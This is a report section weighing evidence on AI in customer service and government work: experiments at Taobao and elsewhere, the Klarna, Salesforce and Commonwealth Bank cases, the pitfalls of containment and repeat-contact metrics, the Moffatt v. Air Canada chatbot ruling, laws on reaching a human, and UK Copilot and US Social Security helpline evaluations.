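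AI may still be at a disadvantage when asking people to do something they don't want to do. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, found that AI was much less effective than human callers at getting borrowers to make overdue payments. Much of the gap closed when people took over the calls after six days. But a year later, borrowers whom AI had called first had repaid 1 per cent less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later ones. They may have felt less bound by a promise to a machine. A newer AI caller might do better. Customer service is also an easier case, because a customer who wants a refund doesn't need persuading to accept it.

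None of these experiments repeats Luo's with a current model and ordinary customer-service requests. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) describes a registered trial in which an AI phone agent would explain to some of 8,000 customers why an AI was calling them rather than a person, but it gives no results yet. The fall of almost 80 per cent is therefore a poor guide to customer service today, but it would also be wrong to assume that customers no longer care whether they are dealing with an AI.

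### Quicker to reach, but less likely to help

Customers often have to choose between using a chatbot now and waiting for a person. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway surveyed 400 people for *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asking about a recent contact with a chatbot or a human agent. The survey had two rounds, so each figure is given as a range.

| | Chatbot | Human agent |
|---|---|---|
| Waited less than a minute | 77–79% | 24–33% |
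| Got the request resolved | 34–42% | 79–87% |
| Average satisfaction out of 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

People may remember bad experiences better than good ones, and they may have brought different problems to chatbots than to human agents. Chatbots have also improved since many of these contacts. Still, human agents often get the cases a chatbot couldn't handle. If that happened here, they resolved more requests even though theirs were harder.

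A chatbot can save time even if it fails more often than it succeeds. The expected time for a customer who tries it first is:

wait + chat time + (chance of failure × time to start again with a person)

Suppose a chatbot answers immediately, takes three minutes and fails 60 per cent of the time. The wait for a person is ten minutes and the conversation takes six, so going straight to a person takes 16 minutes. Trying the chatbot first takes an average of 3 + (0.6 × 16), or 12.6 minutes. Four in ten customers finish in three minutes, but the other six spend 19 minutes, three more than if they had gone straight to a person.

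The result changes with the wait for a person:

| Wait for a person | Going straight to a person | Trying the chatbot first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 7.8 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 16 minutes | 12.6 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 26 minutes | 18.6 minutes |

If a company introduces the chatbot and dismisses so many staff that the wait for an agent grows from 10 to 20 minutes, customers spend an average of 18.6 minutes getting help, up from 16 before the chatbot. The longer wait gives them even more reason to try the chatbot first, so its usage will probably rise, and the company may present that as proof that customers like it. If the company instead keeps its staff, and customers the chatbot couldn't help wait only five minutes for an agent, the average time to get help falls to 9.6 minutes.

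Kagan and colleagues then tested how people choose. Participants picked one of two channels and had to sit through the resulting wait. They chose the chatbot channel less often than they would have if they had only wanted the shortest average time. The same happened when the researchers removed every mention of chatbots and human agents, so most of the reluctance had nothing to do with AI. People disliked the risk of a long wait and having to go through a second stage after the first one failed. The researchers call this gatekeeper aversion.

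Dislike of AI made participants more reluctant to use the chatbot when waits were long. This effect was slightly stronger when the researchers made the experiment more realistic, for example by having assistants play the human agents in a live chat. But when the two channels differed only in their labels, participants showed no preference for people.

This changes how to read opinion surveys, such as one cited by Astvansh in which 71 per cent of customers preferred a human agent. Some of those people may mainly want to avoid explaining their problem twice. A chatbot could meet that wish by passing on what the customer has already said and connecting them quickly to an agent. More participants chose the chatbot when they could see the average total time for each channel. When waits were short, it also helped if the chatbot said it couldn't handle a request instead of giving an answer that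 might be wrong. The researchers calculate that such changes could reduce staffing costs by up to 19.7 per cent in a moderately busy service, although that figure comes from a model rather than a real company.

The formula assumes that customers find out immediately when the chatbot has failed. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the customer may wait a week before trying again.

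### When a human agent takes over from AI

Taobao's experiment is especially useful because it involved real customer problems and the company recorded what happened next. Taobao let an AI agent talk directly to some customers for 17 days in August 2024 (*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, 2026). During the experiment, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the AI, while another 345 handled all their chats themselves (Tuck School of Business, *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*).

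The system classified 5.8 per cent of requests as suitable for the AI and sent it only those. An algorithm monitored each conversation and called in the supervising worker if the request was too hard for the AI or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in before being called.

When AI handled the suitable requests under supervision, chats were 16.8 per cent shorter, and customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days did not change significantly. Taobao assigned the workers at random, so these are reliable estimates of the effects of supervised AI in this setting.

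The next table compares the outcomes of the 11,069 chats that AI started with those of similar chats that a human agent handled entirely.

| How the chat went | Share | Length | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 | No significant change |
| Algorithm called a worker because the request was too hard | 44% | +19% | No significant change | No significant change |
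| Worker stepped in before the algorithm did | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points, weakly significant |
| Algorithm called a worker because the customer was frustrated | 9% | +41% | −0.93 | +6 points |

When a request was too hard for the AI, workers were able to rescue the chat, although it took the customer longer. They mostly failed when the customer was already frustrated. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, told Tuck School of Business that with strongly negative customers "that rescue may not be effective at all".

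These comparisons are less reliable than the overall result because the researchers couldn't decide at random how a chat would go. They matched chats on twelve characteristics of the request, the customer and the worker, but everyone in the last row got frustrated, while many customers in the matching chats stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers might have been just as unhappy with a human agent. The chats that AI finished alone were probably easier than the chats they were matched with, which would bias that comparison in AI's favor. Workers who stepped in early may also have picked the chats they thought they could save, so their better results don't prove that stepping in early works.

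Workers seemed to make less effort with frustrated customers. They replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and did less to find information and offer solutions, although they showed as much empathy as in other chats. The researchers think workers had learned that these customers were hard to win back. Pay may also have contributed. Taobao paid a quality bonus on requests unsuitable for AI, but it paid for suitable ones by the number of chats, so workers earned no more for calming a frustrated customer than for watching the AI finish a chat alone.

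A company could send frustrated customers to a specialist team. Lu doubts that many people would want to deal with angry customers all day, and suggests that such a team would need extra training, incentives and recognition. If workers handle these customers alongside ordinary chats, the algorithm has to detect frustration sooner.

The chats that AI finished alone, however, account for about two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings, because they were four times as common as chats with frustrated customers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* attributes their low ratings to how the AI communicated, since these customers did not come back significantly more often. A company that cares mainly about cost may find the lower ratings acceptable, unless its customers can easily shop elsewhere.

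Customers who still dealt with a human agent benefited slightly. Workers who supervised AI finished their other chats 1.8 per cent faster and received ratings 0.09 points higher. Across all chats, average length fell by 3.2 per cent, or about 15 seconds, and ratings and repeat contacts did not change significantly.

The experiment is far from showing that Taobao could do without its human agents. The system judged 6 per cent of requests suitable for the AI, which finished only about a third of those alone, or about 2 per cent of all requests. Newer models could probably handle many of the requests that were too hard for the AI in 2024. The experiment also measured how long chats lasted for customers, not how much time workers spent on them. Workers handle about three chats at once, so the 3.2 per cent can't be read as a saving in labour.

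### What happens when AI helps human agents

Some of the best-known evidence for AI in customer service comes from studies in which customers never dealt with AI directly. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an AI assistant that suggested replies to support staff at a Fortune 500 company. The study covered 5,172 agents, according to a set of lecture notes on the paper. Productivity rose by an average of 14 per cent, according to HR Dive's report on an earlier version of the paper, and less skilled staff gained most.

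With a gain of that size, 88 people could do the work of 100. A company might therefore need fewer human agents, even though every customer still talked to one. It doesn't follow that the AI could have handled the customers by itself, because staff could correct or ignore a bad suggestion before customers saw it.

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assistant at Taobao in January and February 2024, about six months before the experiment with supervised AI. They randomly gave it to about half of 5,940 human agents, all with less than a year's experience. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

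Access to the assistant reduced the time needed to identify the problem by 8.2 per cent, or about three seconds, and the length of the whole chat by 1.1 per cent, or six seconds. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points. These are intent-to-treat estimates, and staff used the suggestions in only 21.5 per cent of chats. For staff who used the assistant because they had access to it, going from never using it to always using it is estimated to shorten chats by 4.2 per cent and raise ratings by 0.18 points. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again within three days did not change.

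Customers also had less to do. When human agents used the assistant, their customers wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures.

The assistant's effect on ratings differed greatly between human agents. Among the fifth of agents with the lowest ratings before the experiment, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points. Among the fifth with the highest, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and the share of their customers who contacted Taobao again rose by 0.9 percentage points. Top performers who used the assistant seem to have spent more time in their other chats and kept customers waiting. These effects are hard to reconcile with an average gain of only 0.04 points unless the lowest-rated agents worked far fewer days than the others, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

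The two Taobao experiments tested different systems on different requests, but together they show why an assistant's success is weak evidence for replacing staff. Customers' ratings rose slightly when AI suggested replies and a person chose what to send, but fell when AI wrote to customers directly. In the experiment with the assistant, human agents decided which suggestions were good enough to send. They often sent them unchanged, and the AI could have sent those itself, but the company would have had to know beforehand which ones were good enough.

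A year-long experiment at another company found that a chatbot's failure can affect the human agent who takes over. Zhang and Narayandas studied 138 human agents and more than 250,000 conversations. The company gave agents an AI assistant on different dates, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting, according to the web appendix of *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* reports that agents with the assistant replied 22 per cent faster, and their messages showed more empathy and contained more information. For agents completely new to the job, the estimated reduction in response time was about 70 per cent.

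But when a chatbot had failed to help and the human agent who took over replied very quickly, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies made them feel better about the conversation.

The assistant also did little for customers who were complaining again about the same problem. The Harvard Business School AI Institute gives the example of deliveries that keep going wrong, which a more sympathetic reply doesn't fix.

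### Why a repeat contact is an imperfect measure

Both Taobao experiments use repeat contacts to judge whether customers got their problems solved. This is better than using a containment rate, which ignores whether customers have to come back, or ratings alone, since customers rated only about one chat in six. But customers who give up don't contact the company again either, so repeat contacts can miss unsolved problems.

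The share of customers who contact a company again can be a misleading measure of how many problems were solved. Suppose human agents deal with 1,000 customers and solve 700 of their problems. Of the other 300 customers, 200 come back. An AI system deals with 1,000 similar customers and solves 600 of their problems. Of the other 400, 200 come back and 200 give up because they expect to get the AI again. The repeat contact rate is 20 per cent in both cases, but the human agents have solved 100 more problems. The measure can also make AI look worse than it is, because customers may return more readily with small follow-up questions if reaching the AI takes no effort.

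Human agents at Taobao were not a very high standard for a chatbot to meet. In the experiment with the assistant, 38 per cent of customers contacted the company again about the same issue within three days. Those customers had already been through Taobao's older chatbot, which had probably handled many of the easy requests. Ni and colleagues also point out that the company's rules limited what staff could offer, and that the assistant did not change those rules. It could help an agent explain a refusal faster and more politely, but the agent still could not give a refund that the rules did not allow. A chatbot with permission to refund $20 could solve some problems that a human agent without that permission could not.

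## What did companies find after replacing service staff?

Companies that moved customer service work to AI have generally kept the AI, but some found they needed more people than they had planned. The payments company Klarna went back to hiring human agents fifteen months after announcing that its chatbot did the work of 700 of them. Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 job cuts within weeks. The software company Salesforce cut its support staff by nearly half, and its AI has since taken on more conversations. Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves, and few show how many customers got their problems solved.

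### How to read a company's figures

Companies publish the containment rate, also called the deflection rate, more often than any other figure. The software company Smarsh, for example, announced a 72 per cent "self-service deflection rate" for its AI agent, Archie, in *Smarsh Scales Salesforce's Agentforce After Delivering Strong Customer Support Results* (2026). This figure, like IBM's 94 per cent for its HR chatbot, may include people who gave up.

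The count of contained chats may also include people who came back. If a customer uses the chatbot on Monday and phones about the same problem on Thursday, a company that keeps separate records for chats and calls will count one contained chat and one new call. To find the repeat contact, the company has to recognise the customer in both systems and check whether the subject was the same.

Companies often add that customers rate the AI as highly as human agents, but the AI usually gets the simpler requests, which are easier to answer well. Suppose human agents used to average 4.5 out of 5 on simple requests and 3.5 on difficult ones. If the AI takes over the simple requests and averages 3.5, the two get equal ratings, although customers with simple requests are less satisfied than before.

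The definition of a resolved issue is starting to affect what companies pay. *Salesforce launches Help Agent to simplify AI customer service deployment* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Salesforce now offers a price per resolution, charged only when its AI agent settles an issue from start to finish by itself. Buyers have good reason to ask whether an issue counts as resolved when the customer stops replying, because if so, they pay for customers who gave up.

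### What a thousand contacts cost

An example with invented prices shows how these details affect the saving. Human agents can handle a company's 1,000 contacts for $6 each, or $6,000 in total. The company instead has a chatbot answer everyone first, at $1 per contact. Each contact that a human agent takes over costs a further $7.20, because the agent has to read the earlier conversation and the remaining cases are harder. The chatbot closes 60 per cent of the contacts, but 15 per cent of those customers come back and reach a person.

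| | Contacts | Cost per contact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 1,000 | $1.00 | $1,000 |
| Human agent takes over | 400 | $7.20 | $2,880 |
| Customer comes back to a human agent | 90 | $7.20 | $648 |
| **All contacts** | | | **$4,528** |

The company saves $1,472, or about a quarter of its costs. It can report a containment rate of 60 per cent, but the chatbot solved at most 510 problems, because 90 of the 600 customers came back. If the company didn't connect those 90 contacts to the earlier chats, it would overestimate its savings at $2,120.

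If p is the share of contacts the chatbot closes, the average cost per contact is:

$1 + $7.20 × (1 − 0.85p)

This equals $6 when p is about 0.36, so a chatbot that closes fewer than about 36 per cent of contacts costs this company more than having people handle them all. The result also depends on the share of customers who come back. If half of the 600 did, the total would be $6,040 and the company would lose money even with a containment rate of 60 per cent.

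These figures don't include the customers' time. Suppose that before the chatbot, each of the 1,000 customers waited ten minutes for a person and then talked for six, or 267 hours in total. With the chatbot, everyone spends three minutes with it and 490 of them also need a person. If the wait for a person is still ten minutes, the total falls to 181 hours, so customers benefit as well as the company. If the company has cut so many staff that the wait is 30 minutes, the total rises to 344 hours. At $20 an hour, the extra 77 hours are worth about $1,550, slightly more than the $1,472 the company saves.

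### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched an AI assistant with OpenAI in early 2024. A month later, Klarna announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). The company also said customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25 per cent fewer repeat inquiries and resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

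The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence than a containment rate, though it covers only one month. The figure of 700 agents is harder to interpret. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations handled one at a time would take human agents about 420,000 hours, a month's work for some 2,600 people. Klarna's figure makes sense if its agents handled nearly four chats at once, or if the 11 minutes included time customers spent waiting. In the second case, much of the drop from 11 minutes to two came from shorter waits, which helped customers but saved Klarna no labour.

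The saving in 2024 was close to the forecast. Klarna reported in the filing for its stock-market listing that it saved $39 million and that the assistant was doing the work of more than 800 people, according to The Information. The publication called the savings "pitifully small" after so much publicity.

In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting human agents again, CX Dive reports. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers should always be able to speak to a person, and called the new workforce an "Uber type" one. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester told the publication that customers had complained of generic answers and that the AI couldn't handle more complicated questions. She thought Klarna had cut costs without considering the long-term effect on customers, and had lost employees who knew the company well.

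Klarna maintained that satisfaction had not dropped. Both accounts could be true, because an average can hide a small group of very unhappy customers. Suppose every customer used to give a rating of 4.2. If nine in ten have simple questions and now give 4.5 because the answer is immediate, while the tenth has a difficult problem and gives 2, the average rises to 4.25. A lender has particular reason to worry about customers with difficult problems, because they may be disputing a debt.

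Klarna kept its AI assistant when it brought people back. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. But CX Dive points out that customer service and operations cost Klarna $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. That is a rise of 19 per cent, while the number of active users grew by 32 per cent, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth. The assistant could therefore have saved money even though total costs rose. These figures can't show how much it saved, because Klarna used the assistant in both years and "operations" covers more than answering customers.

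In February 2026, Klarna reported that since the end of 2022 its revenue had grown by 104 per cent, while its operating expenses had fallen by 8 per cent and its number of employees by 49 per cent. Computer Weekly says the workforce shrank from about 5,500 to below 3,000 as people left and AI took on their work, but CX Dive says Klarna also laid people off. The figures cover the whole company, including programmers and marketing staff, so they suggest that Klarna can run its business with far fewer employees but don't show how well its customer service works.

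### Salesforce

Salesforce sells software for managing customers, including Agentforce, a system for building AI agents. It put Agentforce on its own help site in early 2025. In ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*, published that September, chief executive Benioff calls the company "customer zero" for the product. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that AI had by then handled about 1.5 million conversations and human agents about the same number, with "nearly identical" satisfaction scores. Benioff said he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

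Many of the 4,000 did not lose their jobs. Salesforce says it moved hundreds of support engineers to other parts of the company, such as contract renewals and advising customers, and did not replace some others who left. It has not published how many of the 4,000 were moved and how many left without being replaced.

The best figures on the overall effect come from *AI's next act* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026), a commentary by two consultants who studied Salesforce. Agentforce handled 3 million conversations in just over a year. Support cases fell by 8 per cent, or more than 170,000, although Salesforce had gained customers. The company was saving $100 million a year.

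Salesforce says the AI resolves 63 per cent of customers' questions. At that rate it would have resolved about 1.9 million of the 3 million conversations, yet the number of cases fell by only 170,000. Growth in the number of customers would explain part of the difference, since more customers would have meant more cases without the AI. But most of the conversations probably replaced something other than a request to a human agent. A customer who would once have searched the help pages, or put up with a minor problem, can now ask the AI. This helps customers, but the number of AI conversations greatly overstates how much work human agents have been spared.

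The fall in cases is also too small to explain the fall in staff. If people handled all the cases, each of the 5,000 employees would have two-thirds more than each of the 9,000 did before. So the count may include cases that AI settled, or Salesforce may have made its remaining staff faster in other ways. The $100 million comes to $25,000 for each of the 4,000 posts, much less than an experienced support engineer usually costs. Salesforce may be subtracting the cost of the AI, or leaving out people who moved to other jobs at the company.

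Salesforce is nevertheless the best-documented case of a large replacement that has lasted. More than a year after it started, the AI was handling more conversations, offered live chat in seven languages, and, according to the company, satisfied customers about as well as people did. Salesforce has a great deal to gain from this account because it makes AI agents for customer service, and in June 2026 it agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, another company that makes them (Salesforce, 2026).

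Job cuts at Salesforce have continued, but they provide little evidence about customer support. In *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*, Stan (2026) reports that the official notices for the August cuts did not cite AI, although Benioff credited it.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank reversed its plan before replacing anyone. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of a new AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bot sorted incoming calls, and the bank said the bot was reducing the number that staff had to answer.

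Employees disagreed, describing rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders answering phones in the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then conceded that workloads had increased and that the 45 roles were not redundant, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). Chief executive Matt Comyn said the bank had apologised to staff.

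The bank said in a statement that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). It offered the employees their existing jobs, a move to another role or voluntary redundancy, so some may have left. The reversal doesn't mean the bank gave up the bot.

The bank had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). Even if it had, that seems too few to make 45 people unnecessary. At eight minutes each, 2,000 calls take about 267 hours, the work of seven people on a 38-hour week. Each call would have to take 51 minutes to occupy 45 people. Breaks, paperwork and quiet periods would raise the number above seven, but probably not to 45. To make that many people unnecessary,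 the bot would probably also have had to make the remaining calls much shorter.

The increase in calls shows that the bank decided how many people it needed before it knew how many calls they would get. It doesn't prove that the bot failed, because calls can rise for unrelated reasons, such as a change in interest rates. The bank could have made the same saving, if there was one, by waiting a few months and leaving posts empty as people resigned, and it would not have had to apologise for cutting jobs.

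The union did much to expose the mistake. Employees can easily notice overtime and team leaders answering phones, but customers who wait longer or give up have nobody to compare experiences with. Where staff have no union or tribunal to go to, a similar mistake could last much longer.

### Saving time without replacing the adviser

The cosmetics company L'Oréal says AI that helps its human advisers has cut handling time per case by 64 per cent. Sending a customer a discount code used to take an adviser ten minutes and about 15 screens, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Now the adviser types an instruction to the AI.

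If that applied to all of an adviser's work, 36 people could do what 100 did before, and customers could still talk to a person. That would be a bigger reduction than Salesforce made. But much of the improvement must come from advisers no longer having to click through 15 screens. Better ordinary software could also have fixed that, just as IBM helped its employees by merging its types of leave. A company whose systems already work well should expect a smaller gain.

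### Surveys of regret and rehiring

A few prominent cases can't show how common reversals are, so news reports often cite surveys. The most quoted figure is from Forrester, which says 55 per cent of employers regret laying off workers because of AI. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, repeats it without saying how many employers Forrester asked or how it worded the question. The figure presumably covers only employers that had made such layoffs. An employer that regrets them may wish it had kept everyone, or only that it had chosen different people to lay off or handled the announcement better.

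Forrester also forecasts that companies will reverse half of all layoffs attributed to AI, with the jobs returning offshore or at much lower pay. If the forecast is right, a company can go back to using people and still save money, at the expense of its former employees. Forrester sells research and advice to companies deciding how to use AI.

The talent-assessment firm SHL surveyed workers instead. According to International Business Times' *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (2026), 52 per cent of workers in the United States and Britain had experienced or heard of companies asking people to return after AI replaced them, so someone who had only read about Klarna could answer yes. In the United States, 19 per cent had first-hand experience of this, as did 13 per cent in Britain. Even these figures don't measure how many people companies rehired,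 because a whole team can experience one person's return first-hand.

In a 2025 poll by Gartner, which like Forrester sells research and advice, 95 per cent of 163 customer service leaders planned to keep human agents while they worked out what role AI should have. Salesforce would belong to that 95 per cent despite its cuts, because it kept 5,000 people, so the figure is weaker evidence against replacing staff than news reports sometimes suggest. In a later and more informative Gartner survey, only 20 per cent of 321 service leaders said they had reduced the number of human agents because of AI, so Klarna and Salesforce were unusual by that measure.

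In October 2025, Qualtrics, which sells customer survey software, published a survey of more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said they got no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI in general. The comparison is somewhat unfair to customer service, because people choose to ask a chatbot for a recipe, but they contact a company when something has gone wrong, and sometimes the company makes them use its AI. People who reported no benefit may also have had their problem solved. For example, someone who got a refund from the AI might say it was no benefit because a person would have been just as good.

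### Who answers for a chatbot's mistakes?

A company that replaces an employee with a chatbot is still responsible for what the chatbot tells customers, at least according to the best-known ruling on the question, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to an Air Canada web page that said the opposite. The airline refused to pay the reduction.

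Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline had to take reasonable care that the information there was accurate. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, or C$812 including interest and fees.

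The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a customer who had relied on a specific false statement and kept a screenshot of it. A customer who spoke to a voice bot may have no record unless the company provides one. Moffatt also waited more than a year to get the money. If a chatbot gave 100 customers the same wrong answer and only one of them went to a tribunal, the company would pay that customer C$812 and keep about C$64,000 that it owed the others. Liability therefore gives a company only a weak reason to check answers that involve small sums, unless customers can complain easily or a regulator acts for all of them.

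### The right to reach a person

Few laws give customers a general right to speak to a human agent. The European Union's data-protection regulation lets people ask for a person to step in when a company makes a decision about them entirely by computer, but only if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A refused loan would normally qualify, but a chatbot's wrong answer about a parcel would not. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have also let customers ask for a person before they sign, and in justified cases afterwards, if the company uses a chatbot or similar tool to explain the product.

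Spain adopted a broader law in December 2025 and gave companies a year to comply. It bars large companies and providers of basic services, such as energy and telecoms, from making an automated system the only way to contact them. The United States had no general federal right of this kind when Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice proposed one in 2025. Their bill would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer anyone who asks to a human agent in the United States.

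A right to speak to a person doesn't help customers much if they have to wait an hour for an answer, as the example of the 1,000 contacts suggests. Spain's law therefore also requires companies to answer 95 per cent of calls in under three minutes. To meet that requirement, a company has to keep enough staff for the customers its chatbot can't help, though the law can't ensure that those staff are allowed to give refunds.

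## Does AI reduce the burden in public administration?

British civil servants who tried an AI assistant estimated that it saved them 19 to 26 minutes a day, but their departments' evaluations don't show that the public got decisions any sooner. Callers to the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, now wait much less time. Automation has helped, and so has moving employees to the phones, but the agency doesn't ask callers who deal only with the automated system whether it solved their problem. An office can also save staff time by giving citizens more to do, as Australia did on a large scale with its Robodebt scheme.

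### What British officials saved

Twelve government organisations tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant tested in the 66-firm experiment, in the last three months of 2024, with licences for 20,000 officials. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. The 7,115 officials who answered a survey estimated their own savings by choosing a range, from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour, and the researchers used the middle of each range to calculate the average.

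The people who answered the survey were probably keener on Copilot than those who didn't. Only 2 per cent of them said they hadn't used it, but usage records show that about a fifth of licence holders hadn't opened it in the previous 30 days. If the people who didn't answer saved half as much time as those who did, the average would fall to about 18 minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations, also ran its own study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). In it, 300 of about 1,000 licence holders kept a diary for a week. For each of 1,424 tasks, they recorded how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators counted the time spent on a task as lost if the person didn't use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot.

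| Task | Hours saved per task | After counting unused and extra work as lost time |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Analysing data | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Making presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

This test is strict, because some of the extra work may have been worth doing. Even so, the adjusted savings across all tasks total roughly 25 minutes per diarist per working day, almost the same as in the larger trial. Four-fifths of the diarists had volunteered for a licence, so this figure is probably also too high for staff in general.

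The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks with or without Copilot. Those with Copilot summarised two reports in 13 minutes instead of 42, and more accurately. They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for people without it. Copilot users analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. Only five or six people did each task, so one unusually skilled person could account for much of the difference in any result.

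The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive, but productivity was not a key aim of its evaluation and the evaluators collected little data on it. Six colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed an improvement in those who had it. Some users said they spent the saved time on more strategic work, others on training or a lunchtime walk. Staff in the two trials thought they saved similar amounts of time, but neither trial shows how much more work their departments got done.

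A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), has a better comparison. It surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence. After adjusting for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and attitudes to AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and the savings were again self-reported, so enthusiasm may explain some of the difference. The result is still believable, because in the 66-firm experiment a licence cut time on email by about 16 minutes per working day.

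The department gave Copilot licences only to staff in its central offices, not to staff in Jobcentres, where unemployed people go for help with benefits and finding work.

### Why a faster document may not mean a faster decision

Suppose a benefits office receives 100 claims a week and can decide 100, but 1,000 are already waiting, so a new claimant waits ten weeks. If AI saves time only for the office's policy team, that wait stays the same. If it lets the people who decide claims handle 105 a week, the backlog shrinks by five a week and takes almost four years to clear. At 120 a week, it clears in about a year. Faster drafting doesn't help with a claim that is waiting for a letter from the claimant's doctor.

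*Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the Home Office's tests of AI tools to support asylum decisions. One tool summarised interviews with asylum seekers and saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case. But 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the Home Office removed those summaries from the pilot.

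In everyday use, a caseworker wouldn't know which summaries to remove. Spending 23 minutes checking a summary against the transcript would cancel out the time saved, but a caseworker who misses a mistake may refuse protection to someone who needs it. The applicant then has to find the mistake and appeal, which takes the applicant, a lawyer and a tribunal far longer than 23 minutes.

An agency can save more by automating an entire simple case. The Social Security Administration (2026) says it has automatically processed, from application to decision, more than 340,000 claims for Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people. Most of these claims depend on age and work history, which the agency has on record. The agency is extending the system to some retirement claims, but it did not give an error rate in its announcement.

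Disability claims are harder to automate because somebody has to judge medical evidence, which can run to 1,000 pages. Claims took an average of 195 days between October 2025 and April 2026, down from 230 two years earlier, according to figures the Social Security Administration sent to the Senate. The agency uses AI to organise medical records, but the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from AI.

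### What happened to 94 million calls

In April 2025, the Social Security Administration introduced an AI phone bot on its national helpline. The bot greets callers and asks how it can help, according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* by AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Callers can say "agent" to ask for a person.

The best evidence on the helpline is *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit the SSA Office of the Inspector General conducted at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. It covers the fiscal year from October 2024 to September 2025.

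| What happened to the call | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 35 million | 37% |
| An employee handled it | 33 million | 35% |
| The caller gave up, or a callback failed | 23 million | 25% |
| The caller got a busy signal | 3 million | 3% |

Automation here includes both the bot, which answers 74 common questions, and older menus that let callers order a replacement Medicare card or check a claim. The agency counts a call as handled if the caller got an automated response and never reached an employee. Like a containment rate, this count includes people who hung up after a useless answer. Until April 2025, the agency counted responses instead of calls, so someone who asked about a replacement card and then about the nearest office counted twice.

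Only callers who had spoken to an employee could take the agency's post-call survey, and 87 per cent of those who answered said the agency had resolved their issue at the first contact. The agency reads transcripts of automated calls and collects comments on its website, but it has no comparable figure for the 35 million calls that automation handled. It could get one by phoning a random sample of those callers a week later.

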